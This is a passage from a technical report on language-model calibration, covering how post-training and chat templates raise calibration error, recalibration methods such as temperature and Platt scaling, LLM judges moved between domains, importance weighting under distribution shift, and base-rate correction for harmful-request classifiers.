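Their comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B isolates the effect of the training method better than the GPT-4 diagrams do. The first is the base model, the second was fine-tuned to imitate example responses, and the third also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The second version, whose fine-tuning used the text-prediction penalty, stayed fairly well calibrated, while the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, although the comparison covers only one family of models.

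They also tested the requirement that a model can predict its answer in advance. They trained small add-ons to five base models to predict the spread of each model's answers from the question alone. On grade-school maths, calibration was better where this prediction was easy to learn.

Fifty samples give a noisy measure of confidence. If a model would give an answer 70% of the time, the measured share will typically be off by 6 or 7 points. This adds some error to every result, but it can't explain why post-trained models look worse, since shares close to 100% have less noise.

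### The chat format

Post-training changes how people use a model as well as its probabilities. A post-trained model, often called an instruct model, normally receives each question inside a chat template, which marks some text as the user's and some as the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effects by testing six open models on MMLU as base models, as instruct models with a plain prompt, and as instruct models with the chat template. They measured these calibration errors from the probabilities of the answer letters:

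| Model | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

On average, instruction tuning raised calibration error by 13.1 points and accuracy by 3.7 points. The chat template raised them by a further 2.7 and 1.1 points, respectively. Most of the increase in calibration error therefore comes from instruction tuning. The template's effect is small for any single model, but the error rose in all six models.

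The calibration errors in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' table are probably for the chosen answer alone, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they counted the confidence in all four options, as OpenAI did. But when a model is almost certain of every answer, its calibration error across all four options can be only about half its error rate. That would be 21% for Gemma 3 4B, and the table lists 42%.

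The calibration errors measured for the base models may be mostly noise. Fifteen of the eighteen reported accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests a test of 285 questions, five from each MMLU subject. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model with similar accuracy would show an error of about 4 to 5 points. A larger test supports this. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the Llama 3.1 8B base model on all 14,042 MMLU questions and found an error of 0.9%, compared with 6.6% here. The prompts differed slightly, but noise is the most likely reason for most of the gap.

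### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether instruct models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each model a question with one of its four options, placed in either the assistant's message or the user's, and asked how likely that option was to be correct. They repeated this for every option and measured confidence in three ways: from the probability of the token "true", as a percentage, and as a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

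| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence in its "own" answer | Extra calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Stated phrase | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

The increase in confidence was statistically significant for every model and every method. One suggested remedy is to present a model's answer as the user's when asking for the model's confidence in it.

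The effect on calibration is harder to generalize to real use. Three of every four options in this test were wrong, so almost any increase in confidence made calibration worse. A chatbot that rates only its chosen answers will be right much more often, so the remedy could remove too much confidence. A developer would need to test the remedy on chosen answers before relying on it.

### Rewards for verified answers

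Many recent models learn to reason from problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding tasks. This removes the reward model's bias towards confident wording, but the reward still doesn't depend on the model's confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model during this kind of training. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured with a version of the ECE that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

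Confidence clearly rose, but it is less clear that overconfidence did. The model answered each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, eight times. If answers to the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, the 240 answers provide about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the accuracy is uncertain by about 7 points. Comparing the model with itself on the same problems removes some of that uncertainty.

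Ma and colleagues' measure of confidence is also a problem. They define it as the product of the token probabilities, but a 500-token solution would need an average token probability of about 0.9997 for its confidence to reach 0.88. They may have used the geometric mean, which describes a typical token, and there is little reason to expect that to match the chance that the final answer is right.

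Ma and colleagues show that the reward never penalizes certainty, which matters when the model later meets a problem it can't solve. They also argue that the reward makes overconfidence inevitable, because every optimal model would put all its probability on a single correct solution. But two different correct solutions earn the same reward, so a model that alternates between them is also optimal.

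#### Rewards that penalize miscalibration

A developer can add such a penalty. One method, RLCR, has the model state its confidence and subtracts the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome from the reward for a right answer. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$, the average reward is

$$p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, its true chance of being right. The expected score is then $p^2$, so the model also gains by being right more often. For example, a model that accurately states 60% scores 0.36 on average, and one that accurately states 70% scores 0.49.

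The combined reward therefore doesn't require a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but Ma and colleagues found one in practice. RLCR and another method of this type lowered the calibration error on AIME problems but also produced lower accuracy than ordinary training. They attribute this to a conflict between the two goals when training an overconfident model. If the model's confident answers are more often right, making right answers more likely also raises its confidence, and lowering its confidence also makes right answers less likely.

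In the paper's own method, the model first writes its solution and then states its confidence. The accuracy reward changes only how it writes the solution, and the calibration reward changes only how it states the confidence. The method uses both the outcome of the individual answer and the share of right answers among several attempts at the same problem as a target for the confidence. The share is less noisy than the individual outcome.

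Across five maths benchmarks, this reduced the ECE from 0.435 for the original model to 0.128. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training and 4.3 points higher than with RLCR. Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to damage calibration, although an error of almost 13 points would still be far too large for the hospital.

### Recovering the loss after training

Developers can try to correct a model's confidences without retraining it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported that a temperature adjustment largely repaired a model's calibration after preference fine-tuning, as one would expect if the training had mainly sharpened the probabilities. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that asking a model to state its confidence could also recover part of the lost calibration, including in their tests of GPT-4.

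The evidence for temperature scaling has held up better. In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that asked about all four options, the average error of instruct models with the chat template was 61% for stated percentages and 29% for the probability of "true". Kong and colleagues tried temperature scaling on three recent models and compared it with a correction of their own that uses no labels. They used MMLU-Redux, a manually checked set of 5,700 MMLU questions, and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. These are the errors for chosen answers:

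| Model and test | Base | Instruct | Temperature scaling | Correction without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Redux | 2.1% | 25.3% | 3.6% | 13.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 5.3% | 16.6% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 6.1% | 13.6% | 2.7% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 3.6% | 21.0% | 4.7% | 10.5% |
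| Ministral-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 13.5% | 16.9% | 11.1% | 5.7% |

Temperature scaling recovered most or all of the loss in every case, although Ministral's error on CommonsenseQA was still 11.1%. It used 1,531 labelled questions to set the temperature for MMLU-Redux and 9,741 for CommonsenseQA.

#### Using the base model as a reference

The correction without labels relies on the base model. If the base model is calibrated, its confidences indicate how often different answers should be right, and the instruct model's confidences may be inconsistent with them.

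In an example from Kong and colleagues, a calibrated reference always gives an investment a 50% chance of doubling in value. A more discriminating forecaster says 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half, which averages 40%. The two can't both be right about the average, so the method makes the smallest change to the second forecaster's numbers that removes the contradiction. If it measures change by squared distance, it raises the 10% and 70% forecasts by 10 points each, to 20% and 80%.

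If the reference is calibrated, this change is certain to reduce the forecaster's average squared error by 0.01, no matter how the true chances are divided between the two groups. But the resulting forecasts may still be badly calibrated. If the true chance is 50% in both groups, forecasts of 20% and 80% are each wrong by 30 points.

Kong and colleagues collect the answers and confidences of the base and instruct models on a set of unlabelled questions, then look for the smallest change to the instruct model's confidences that is consistent with the base model being calibrated. The developer can then apply this change to new answers without running the base model again. This method reduced calibration error by about half to seven eighths in the six cases, and accuracy stayed the same or rose very slightly.

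A perfectly calibrated reference is a strong assumption. Kong and colleagues prove that the method still helps when the reference is slightly miscalibrated, if the contradiction is large enough to outweigh the reference's error. The method also worked well for Ministral on CommonsenseQA, where the base model had an error of 13.5%. But the developer can't tell from unlabelled questions whether the reference is good enough. So even if the correction improves a model, a safety argument still needs separate evidence that the model is calibrated.

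### How many labels reveal the drift

Kong and colleagues suggest using a small labelled set to check that the base model really is better calibrated than the instruct model. To find out how small the set can be, they drew 1,000 random subsets of a given size from each benchmark and computed the ECE of both versions on each subset. They repeated this for sizes from 10 to 1,000, and looked for the smallest at which the base model had the lower error in at least 97.5% of the subsets. They ran the whole search 1,000 times and averaged the results:

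| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Redux | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 110 | 159 | 197 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 49 | 78 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 75 | 126 | 750 |

A few hundred questions are too few to measure a small calibration error precisely, but they can be enough to show that post-training has made a large difference. The difference is small only for Ministral on CommonsenseQA, where the two versions are 3.4 points apart.

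A developer would need more labels than the table lists, however. Kong and colleagues knew from the full benchmark which version was better, and measured how often a subset would give the same result. A developer with only one subset doesn't know which is better, and even if there were no true difference, the base model would come out ahead about half the time. The developer therefore needs a confidence interval for the difference that excludes zero. With the numbers of labels in the table, a 95% interval would exclude zero only about half the time. Raising that to 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many labels, or about 220 for Qwen3-8B on MMLU.

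The figure of 750 labels is an even larger underestimate. The subsets were drawn from only 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions, so any two subsets of 750 share many questions and give similar results. On fresh questions, the same precision would take about 1,900 labels.

The comparison also mixes the effects of fine-tuning and reasoning, because the base models answered immediately while the instruct models reasoned first. Nakkiran and colleagues predict that reasoning can itself disturb calibration. To detect drift from fine-tuning alone, a developer should give both versions the same prompt, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did in their first experiment.

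Detecting drift is easier than ruling it out. A developer who changes a model slightly and wants to keep using the old calibration figure needs to show that the calibration error has grown by less than some small amount. That takes a test large enough to estimate the change within a narrow interval.

### What developers publish

Llama 3.1 8B's measured calibration error varies widely with the version tested and the method used. On MMLU questions, researchers have measured an error of 0.9% for the base model, 11.8% for the instruct model with a plain prompt, 16.7% with the chat template, 26.1% after step-by-step reasoning, and 51.3% when the model states a percentage for every option. The tests differ in size and in which answers they count, but noise can't account for a range this wide. A calibration figure therefore applies only to one checkpoint (a saved version of the model), one prompt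 format, and one way of reading confidence. The hospital would need a figure for the exact version it uses, measured with its own prompts, and a new test after each update.

Developers rarely publish anything that specific. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figure in nine reports, which cover GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. Their review doesn't cover the newest models, and a developer may measure calibration without publishing the result. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark score come with a calibration score, and that evaluators state which kind of confidence they tested.

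Outside researchers can compare the calibration of the base and instruct versions of models with published weights, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They can't do this for GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose base versions are not public, so only the developers can make the comparison that OpenAI published for GPT-4.

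## Language-model judges recalibrated in one domain and used in another

A model's calibration can change when people use it on different questions, even if the model stays the same. Recent papers usually cite *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) for the finding that calibration tends to get worse when the data changes. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports the same for image classifiers calibrated on one collection of pictures and tested on another. Their error was higher on the new collection by all three measures in the paper.

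Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied this problem in judges, language models that grade other models' answers. A judge's confidence is the probability it gives that an answer is correct. A developer might check on maths problems that about 80% of the answers a judge scores at 0.8 are correct, then accept every answer it scores at 0.8 or above. That check is little evidence that the judge's confidence is calibrated for summaries or computer code, even if the judge and its prompt stay the same.

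### Thirteen judges and eight kinds of question

A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 40 questions in each of eight domains, including school maths, general knowledge, reading comprehension, summarization and programming. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and output one number between 0 and 1. The original eight judges were open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Afrin and Shihab later added four newer open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also had the original eight grade a second set of answers, from a small Llama model.

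The study prompted the judges to rate how correct the answer was, from "completely wrong" to "fully correct". A judge that writes 0.5 for a half-right answer is following this instruction, but the study treats the number as a 50% chance that the answer is right. Some of the measured miscalibration may come from the prompt's wording.

In six domains, a fixed rule decided whether an answer was right, for example by running the code. Summaries and TruthfulQA answers were labeled correct if they shared enough words with a reference, and a small language model decided borderline cases. Afrin and Shihab treat these two domains as secondary because their labels are unreliable. When they replaced the small model's judgments on summaries with a strict overlap rule, only 32.5% of the labels stayed the same.

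Afrin and Shihab split the answers in each domain into a group of 24 and a group of 16. To test a transfer, they recalibrated a judge on the 24 answers from one domain and tested it on the 24 from another. They kept the other 16 answers in the new domain for methods that are allowed some labels from it. Eight domains give 56 ordered pairs, so the original eight judges provide 448 transfers, and the whole study has 1,176. These transfers reuse the same few hundred answers, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. Afrin and Shihab account for this by resampling whole judges and whole domains when they compute intervals.

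Most of their comparisons involve two recalibration methods, temperature scaling and Platt scaling. Platt scaling adjusts the log odds with a constant as well as a multiplier, so it can raise or lower all the confidences together:

$$\text{new confidence} = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(s) + b\bigr).$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score, logit turns a probability into log odds, and $\sigma$ turns log odds back into a probability.

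Afrin and Shihab use the Brier score as their main measure. They prefer it to ECE because a judge that gives every answer the same confidence can have a low ECE. Their tests are also too small for ECE. They put 24 answers into four bins of six, and even a perfectly calibrated judge with an accuracy between 50% and 80% would show an average error of 13 to 16 points on such a test. AUROC can't detect a failed transfer, because both methods normally leave the order of the answers unchanged.

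### A borrowed correction

These are the results for the eight original judges on the Qwen model's answers. A lower Brier score is better.

| Recalibration | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling, one other domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, one other domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, all seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
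| Platt scaling, 16 answers from the new domain | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 answers from the new domain | 0.243 | 9% |

Temperature scaling transferred fairly well, and recalibrating with 16 labels from the new domain worked slightly better than any correction fitted in another domain. But even the best method scored barely better than the 0.25 a judge would get by giving every answer 50%, and the uncorrected judges scored much worse. Temperature scaling probably helped mainly by pulling extreme scores towards 50%, which works in almost any domain if the judges are overconfident everywhere.

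Platt scaling can fail in a new domain because its constant can reflect how often answers are right in the original domain. In a fifth of the fits, $a$ was close to zero, so the corrected confidence was almost the same for every answer. For example, if 20% of the original answers were right, the judge would give every answer a confidence of about 20%, which would be about 50 percentage points too low in a domain where 70% are right.

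Platt scaling fitted in another domain did more harm to better judges. The four newer open models averaged 0.299 before correction. Scaling from another domain raised their average to 0.317 and made 55% of transfers worse, while scaling with 16 labeled answers from the new domain lowered it to 0.181. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0.232 to 0.284 with the correction from another domain, and to 0.180 with the 16 labels. Claude is only one model, but the pattern makes sense, since a wrong correction can do more damage to confidences that are already good.

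Afrin and Shihab also tried a simple rule that accepts an answer if its confidence is at least 50%. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%. They report that the average loss per decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728, where deferring has a loss of 0.5. If accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 1, the 0.728 can't be right, because with 63% of the answers deferred, the average would be at most 0.685 even if every accepted answer was wrong.

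Sixteen labels may be enough to improve a judge, but they are far too few to show that it is well calibrated, because an accuracy measured on 16 answers is typically off by up to 12 points.

### What a difference in accuracy can prove

Developers often know a model's accuracy in several domains, so they might use a drop in accuracy as a sign that its calibration has changed. Such a drop proves miscalibration only if the model's average confidence doesn't fall with it.

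Suppose a judge has an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 80% on maths. On code, its accuracy is 60% and its average confidence is 78%. Accuracy has fallen by 20 points and confidence by 2, so the calibration error on code is at least 18 points. In general, if average confidence equals accuracy in the old domain,

$$\text{error in new domain} \;\ge\; |\text{change in accuracy}| - |\text{change in average confidence}|.$$

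If average confidence had also fallen to 60%, the bound would be zero, but the true error could still be large. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a judge that assigns 25% confidence to half the answers and 75% to the other half. These confidences are accurate in the old domain. In one new domain they remain accurate, while in another the answers given 25% are right 75% of the time and those given 75% are right 25% of the time. Overall accuracy is 50% in all three domains, but the calibration error is zero in the first new domain and 50 points in the second.

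In practice, models can also lose the same amount of accuracy and end up with very different calibration errors. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state their confidence on maths problems, then tested them on GPQA (graduate-level science) and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Its method has the model state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The table compares this method with a simplified version of an earlier one, CoCA, in which the model states its confidence only before reasoning. Both results are for a 30-billion-parameter model.

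| Test | CoCA version: accuracy | CoCA version: ECE | CALIBER: accuracy | CALIBER: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (training domain) | 83% | 2.3 points | 82% | 2.2 points |
| GPQA | 61% | 19.0 points | 58% | 2.5 points |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 18.3 points | 57% | 11.1 points |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 75.6 points | 5% | 39.9 points |

All four calibration errors for the CoCA version are what one would expect from a model that reports about 80% confidence on every question. For such a model, calibration error rises almost exactly as much as accuracy falls. The CoCA version's AUROC of 0.508 on maths, little better than chance, supports this explanation. CALIBER lost slightly more accuracy on GPQA, but its confidence fell too, and its calibration error hardly changed. A developer who looked only at accuracy on maths and GPQA could not have told the two models apart.

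In the judge study, the difference in accuracy between two domains poorly predicted how much Platt scaling would help or harm. The correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 on the Llama model's answers. However, Afrin and Shihab estimated each accuracy from 16 answers, so a difference between two of them is typically off by up to 18 points from chance alone, which weakens any correlation. Their result is good evidence against relying on a difference measured on a few answers, but weaker evidence that the true difference is uninformative. The judge's uncorrected Brier score on the same 16 answers from the new domain predicted the outcome better for both sets of answers.

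Afrin and Shihab also turn the bound into a formal test. The test subtracts an allowance for sampling error and rejects a correction if the remaining error is above a chosen limit. With 16 labels in each domain, the allowance was about 267 points. A difference in accuracy can't exceed 100 points, so the test never rejected a correction. With 1,024 labels in each domain, the allowance was still about 33 points, and the test rejected only 13% of corrections with a true error above 10 points.

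The test is weak partly because it relies on the old domain. A developer with labels from the new domain can directly compare accuracy with average confidence there. The same method then needs an allowance of only about 11 points for 1,024 labels, and the result is never worse than that of the test relying on the old domain.

### Covariate shift and conditional shift

A change of domain can affect calibration in different ways. Suppose the hospital's model gives 90% confidence to every answer in a large test. Common conditions make up 80% of the test cases, and the model is right in 96% of those cases. Rare conditions make up the other 20%, and the model is right in 66% of those. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 66% = 90%, so it is calibrated on the test.

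Suppose the hospital that buys the model is a specialist centre where half the patients have rare conditions. The model's accuracy there is 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 66% = 81%, so it is overconfident by 9 points. This is covariate shift, because the mix of patients has changed while the model's chance of being right about any given patient has stayed the same.

Now suppose that the patients match those in the test, but a new guideline changes the recommended treatment for a condition that accounts for a tenth of the cases. The model was right about 90% of those cases and is now wrong about all of them. Its accuracy is again 81%, but this time the cause is conditional shift, meaning that the right answer has changed for the same kind of patient.

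A confidence interval from the test doesn't account for either kind of shift. With 10,000 test answers, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy would run from about 89.4% to 90.6%, far above the 81% accuracy in use. The interval shows only how much the result would vary if the developer drew another 10,000 questions from the same source. More test questions would narrow the interval without moving it towards 81%.

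A change in the base rate (how common each correct answer or diagnosis is) is a separate kind of shift and requires a different correction.

### Weighting the test cases

If only the mix of cases has changed, a developer can often correct the calibration figure without labelling any new answers. The method is importance weighting:

1. Find out how common each kind of case is in the test and in deployment.
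2. Give each test case a weight equal to its share in deployment divided by its share in the test.
3. Recompute accuracy and average confidence in each bin, counting each answer in proportion to its weight.
4. Average the gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to its total weight.

At the specialist centre, common conditions make up 50% of cases instead of 80%, so each has a weight of 0.625. Rare conditions make up 50% instead of 20%, so each has a weight of 2.5. In a test of 1,000 cases, the model got 768 of 800 common cases right and 132 of 200 rare ones. The weighted accuracy is

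$$\frac{0.625 \times 768 + 2.5 \times 132}{1000} = 0.81,$$

which is the model's true accuracy at the centre. The weighted calibration error is therefore 9 points.

Language-model inputs rarely fall into such clear categories, so developers often estimate the weights with a classifier. They train it on equal numbers of test and deployment inputs to tell the two apart. If the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of coming from deployment, the input's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

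#### The two conditions

Importance weighting works only if the model is as likely to be right on a given input in deployment as in the test. After the change of guideline, the patients still match those in the test, so every weight is 1 and the weighted accuracy is still 90%, although the true accuracy is 81%. The developer can't detect this from unlabelled patient records, because the records look the same before and after the change. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, any method that uses no labels from the new domain can be off by at least 25 points. Wang similarly argues that nobody can measure calibration without labels.

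The test must also include every kind of case that occurs in deployment. If a fifth of the hospital's patients are children and the test covered only adults, reweighting the test cases cannot correct for the missing children. If the model is right about 90% of the adults, its accuracy over all patients could be anywhere from 72%, if it is wrong about every child, to 92%, if it is right about every child.

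#### The cost in sample size

Uneven weights make the result noisier, because a few answers count for much more than the rest. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted answers that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the specialist centre, 1,000 test cases have an effective sample size of 640. The loss is greater when deployment consists largely of cases that are rare in the test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases have a weight of 10 and the other 950 have a weight of 0.5. The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is 975² / 5,237.5, or about 180 cases. With ten bins and 80% accuracy, the noise floor rises from 3.2 points to about 7.5, if the heavily weighted cases are spread evenly over the bins. For an effective sample size of 1,000 with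 the same mix, the developer would need about 5,500 test cases.

#### Weighting the judges' questions

Afrin and Shihab first tested importance weighting on artificial data built from the judges' scores. When they changed the mix of scores sharply but kept the chance of being right at each score the same, weighting improved the Brier score of Platt scaling from 0.324 to 0.256. When they kept the scores but reversed their relationship to correctness, weighting barely changed the Brier score, from 0.314 to 0.313.

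On the real transfers, the score was 0.362 with or without weighting. Afrin and Shihab attribute this to a lack of overlap between the domains. Their classifier, which used the words and word pairs in each question, could typically separate the two domains perfectly, so nothing in the test resembled deployment. But each classifier was trained on only 40 questions, with none held out to check it. With so few questions and so many different words, a classifier can usually separate even two random samples from the same domain. Their explanation is still plausible, because maths problems and conversations to summarize have little in common.

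The effective sample size did not reveal this problem. It was typically 23.9 out of 24, which would normally mean that weighting had barely reduced precision. But the formula measures only how uneven the weights are. If all 24 maths problems are equally unlike a conversation, they all get the same tiny weight, and the effective sample size is 24. A developer should therefore check that the test covers deployment before relying on this number. The hospital is less exposed to this problem than a developer who moves a judge from maths to summaries, because its patients probably overlap with the test cases.

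### How far calibration error has moved

The size of the change varies greatly between studies:

| What changed | ECE in the original domain | ECE after the change |
|---|---|---|
| CALIBER, 7-billion-parameter model: maths to GPQA | 2.8 points | 9.3 points |
| The same model: maths to TriviaQA | 2.8 points | 8.2 points |
| The same model: maths to SimpleQA | 2.8 points | 29.6 points |
| Binary agreement with a learned score: between maths tests | 4.6 points | 9.5 points |
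| Binary agreement with a learned score: between question-answering tests | 11.9 points | 15.7 points |
| Binary agreement with token probabilities: between maths tests | 4.5 points | 14.0 points |
| Binary agreement with token probabilities: between question-answering tests | 9.4 points | 18.0 points |

The CALIBER figures slightly overstate the change. Finlay and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and chose one partly for its low ECE on the same maths questions they used for the reported results. ECE on new maths questions would probably be a little higher than 2.8 points.

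CALIBER's training still reduced calibration error outside maths. Before that training, the 7-billion-parameter model had errors of 41.9 points on GPQA, 27.6 on TriviaQA and 72.0 on SimpleQA. A method can therefore improve calibration in a new domain and still leave an error several times larger than the one its developer measured in the original domain. The larger model had a lower error on GPQA but higher errors on the other two tests, so greater size didn't consistently reduce the error outside maths.

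Its calibration error was 2.5 points on GPQA and 2.2 on maths, which is the clearest case of calibration carrying over to another domain. The GPQA figure is less precise than it looks, because the model answered only 198 questions, 12 times each. If answers to the same question are correlated at 0.5, they are about as informative as 366 independent answers. Even with only three equally filled bins, a perfectly calibrated model would then show an error of about 3.6 points by chance. The result is consistent with good calibration, but the true error could be a few points higher than 2.5.

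#### Across languages and tasks

The binary-agreement figures come from *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026). The paper's method recalibrates a model without labels by having it answer each question twice and recording whether the two answers agree. The method learns how often answers at each confidence level agree and uses that rate as the new confidence. One version starts from the model's token probabilities, and another first learns a new score from the model's internal activations.

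On maths, the version based on token probabilities had a larger error in a new domain (14.0 points) than the uncorrected token probabilities (10.1 points). Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relationship between token probability and agreement differs between datasets. The learned score transferred better, but its error on maths still doubled. Noise could account for up to about 4 points of the small errors in the original domain, so the real increases may be larger than those in the table.

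Calibration transferred better between languages. Zollo and colleagues divided maths problems in eight languages into groups, such as Romance languages and the rest, then recalibrated on one group and tested on the other. The average error was 7.6 points with the learned score and 8.1 with token probabilities, compared with 13.5 without recalibration. This is encouraging for a developer who moves a maths tutor from French to Russian, but the change was mild because all the problems came from the same benchmark.

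In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), Platt scaling fitted on any one of three datasets also improved calibration on the other two. A correction fitted on another dataset occasionally worked better than one fitted on the same dataset. This can happen when a model is only slightly miscalibrated on a dataset, because there is then little miscalibration for a correction to learn from.

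The successful transfers may all have worked because the model was overconfident in both domains, so a correction that lowered its confidence helped in both. A correction fitted to how often answers are right in one domain is more likely to fail in another.

#### When the ranking survives and when it doesn't

Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin found in *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) that calibration can fail almost completely while the ranking remains good. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to estimate the probability that a video clip contains the evidence needed to answer a question. Calibration works the same way for this probability as for the probability that an answer is correct.

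Of the clips used for training, 69% contained the evidence. On an outside benchmark, only 13% did, but the probe gave an average probability of 94%. That 81-point difference is the whole calibration error. A lower base rate alone should have reduced the average probability, but the average was higher than the share of training clips with evidence. The benchmark clips must also have differed from the training clips in ways that affected the probe's output.

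The probe still ranked the clips usefully, with an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on the new benchmark. Ben-Ami and colleagues used eight labelled videos to choose a new cutoff, which raised the probe's accuracy from 13.8% to 86.5%, but always answering that the evidence is missing would be correct 87% of the time.

Recalibration can't help if a judge's scores no longer rank inputs correctly in the new domain. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested probes that flag unsafe combinations of images and text. With a cutoff set to flag 5% of the safe inputs on one benchmark, the probes flagged up to 79.5% of the safe inputs on another. A new cutoff brought that rate back to about 5%, but the probes' AUROC on the new benchmark was only 0.48 to 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained there.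 Temperature and Platt scaling keep scores in the same order, so neither could have made the probes better at telling safe inputs from unsafe ones. That would require new training on labelled examples from the new benchmark.

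## Classifiers tested at one base rate and used at another

Suppose a developer builds a classifier that reads each request to a chatbot and outputs a score, the probability that the request is harmful. The developer tests it on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. To keep the arithmetic simple, the classifier uses only two scores:

| Score | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share harmful |
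|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.10 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated on this test. In use, only one request in 1,000 is harmful, so a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones. The classifier still gives a score of 0.90 to 90% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, so 900 harmful requests and 99,900 harmless ones get that score. About 0.9% of the requests with that score are harmful.

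The score is off by 89 points because of label shift, not sampling error. Label shift means here that the base rate has changed, but harmful requests look the same as before, and so do harmless ones.

### Correcting the odds

If the developer knows the new base rate, the correction is simple. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a request $x$ is harmful when a share $\pi$ of all requests are:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid x)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{harmful})}{P(x \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

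The first fraction on the right compares how common this request is among harmful and harmless requests. Label shift leaves it unchanged, so only the prior odds, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, need replacing:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{new prior odds}}{\text{old prior odds}}.$$

A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds were 1 to 1 in the test and are 1 to 999 in use, so the new odds are 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%. Other scores shrink in the same way:

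| Score, calibrated at 50% harmful | Probability of harm at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction for any number of classes. It multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Their example is a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people, which sets the base rate at 50%. Researchers who apply the classifier to new patients don't know the true rate.

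Smaller changes in the base rate also affect what a score means. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, estimated that 7.75% of comments on news topics were toxic on Reddit in 2022, compared with 12.93% on YouTube. If toxic comments looked the same on both sites, and non-toxic ones did too, a score that meant a 50% chance of toxicity on Reddit would mean a 64% chance on YouTube.

### Estimating the new base rate without labels

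The new base rate is often unknown, because measuring it directly requires labelling requests from real use. Saerens and colleagues compare two ways to estimate it from unlabelled cases.

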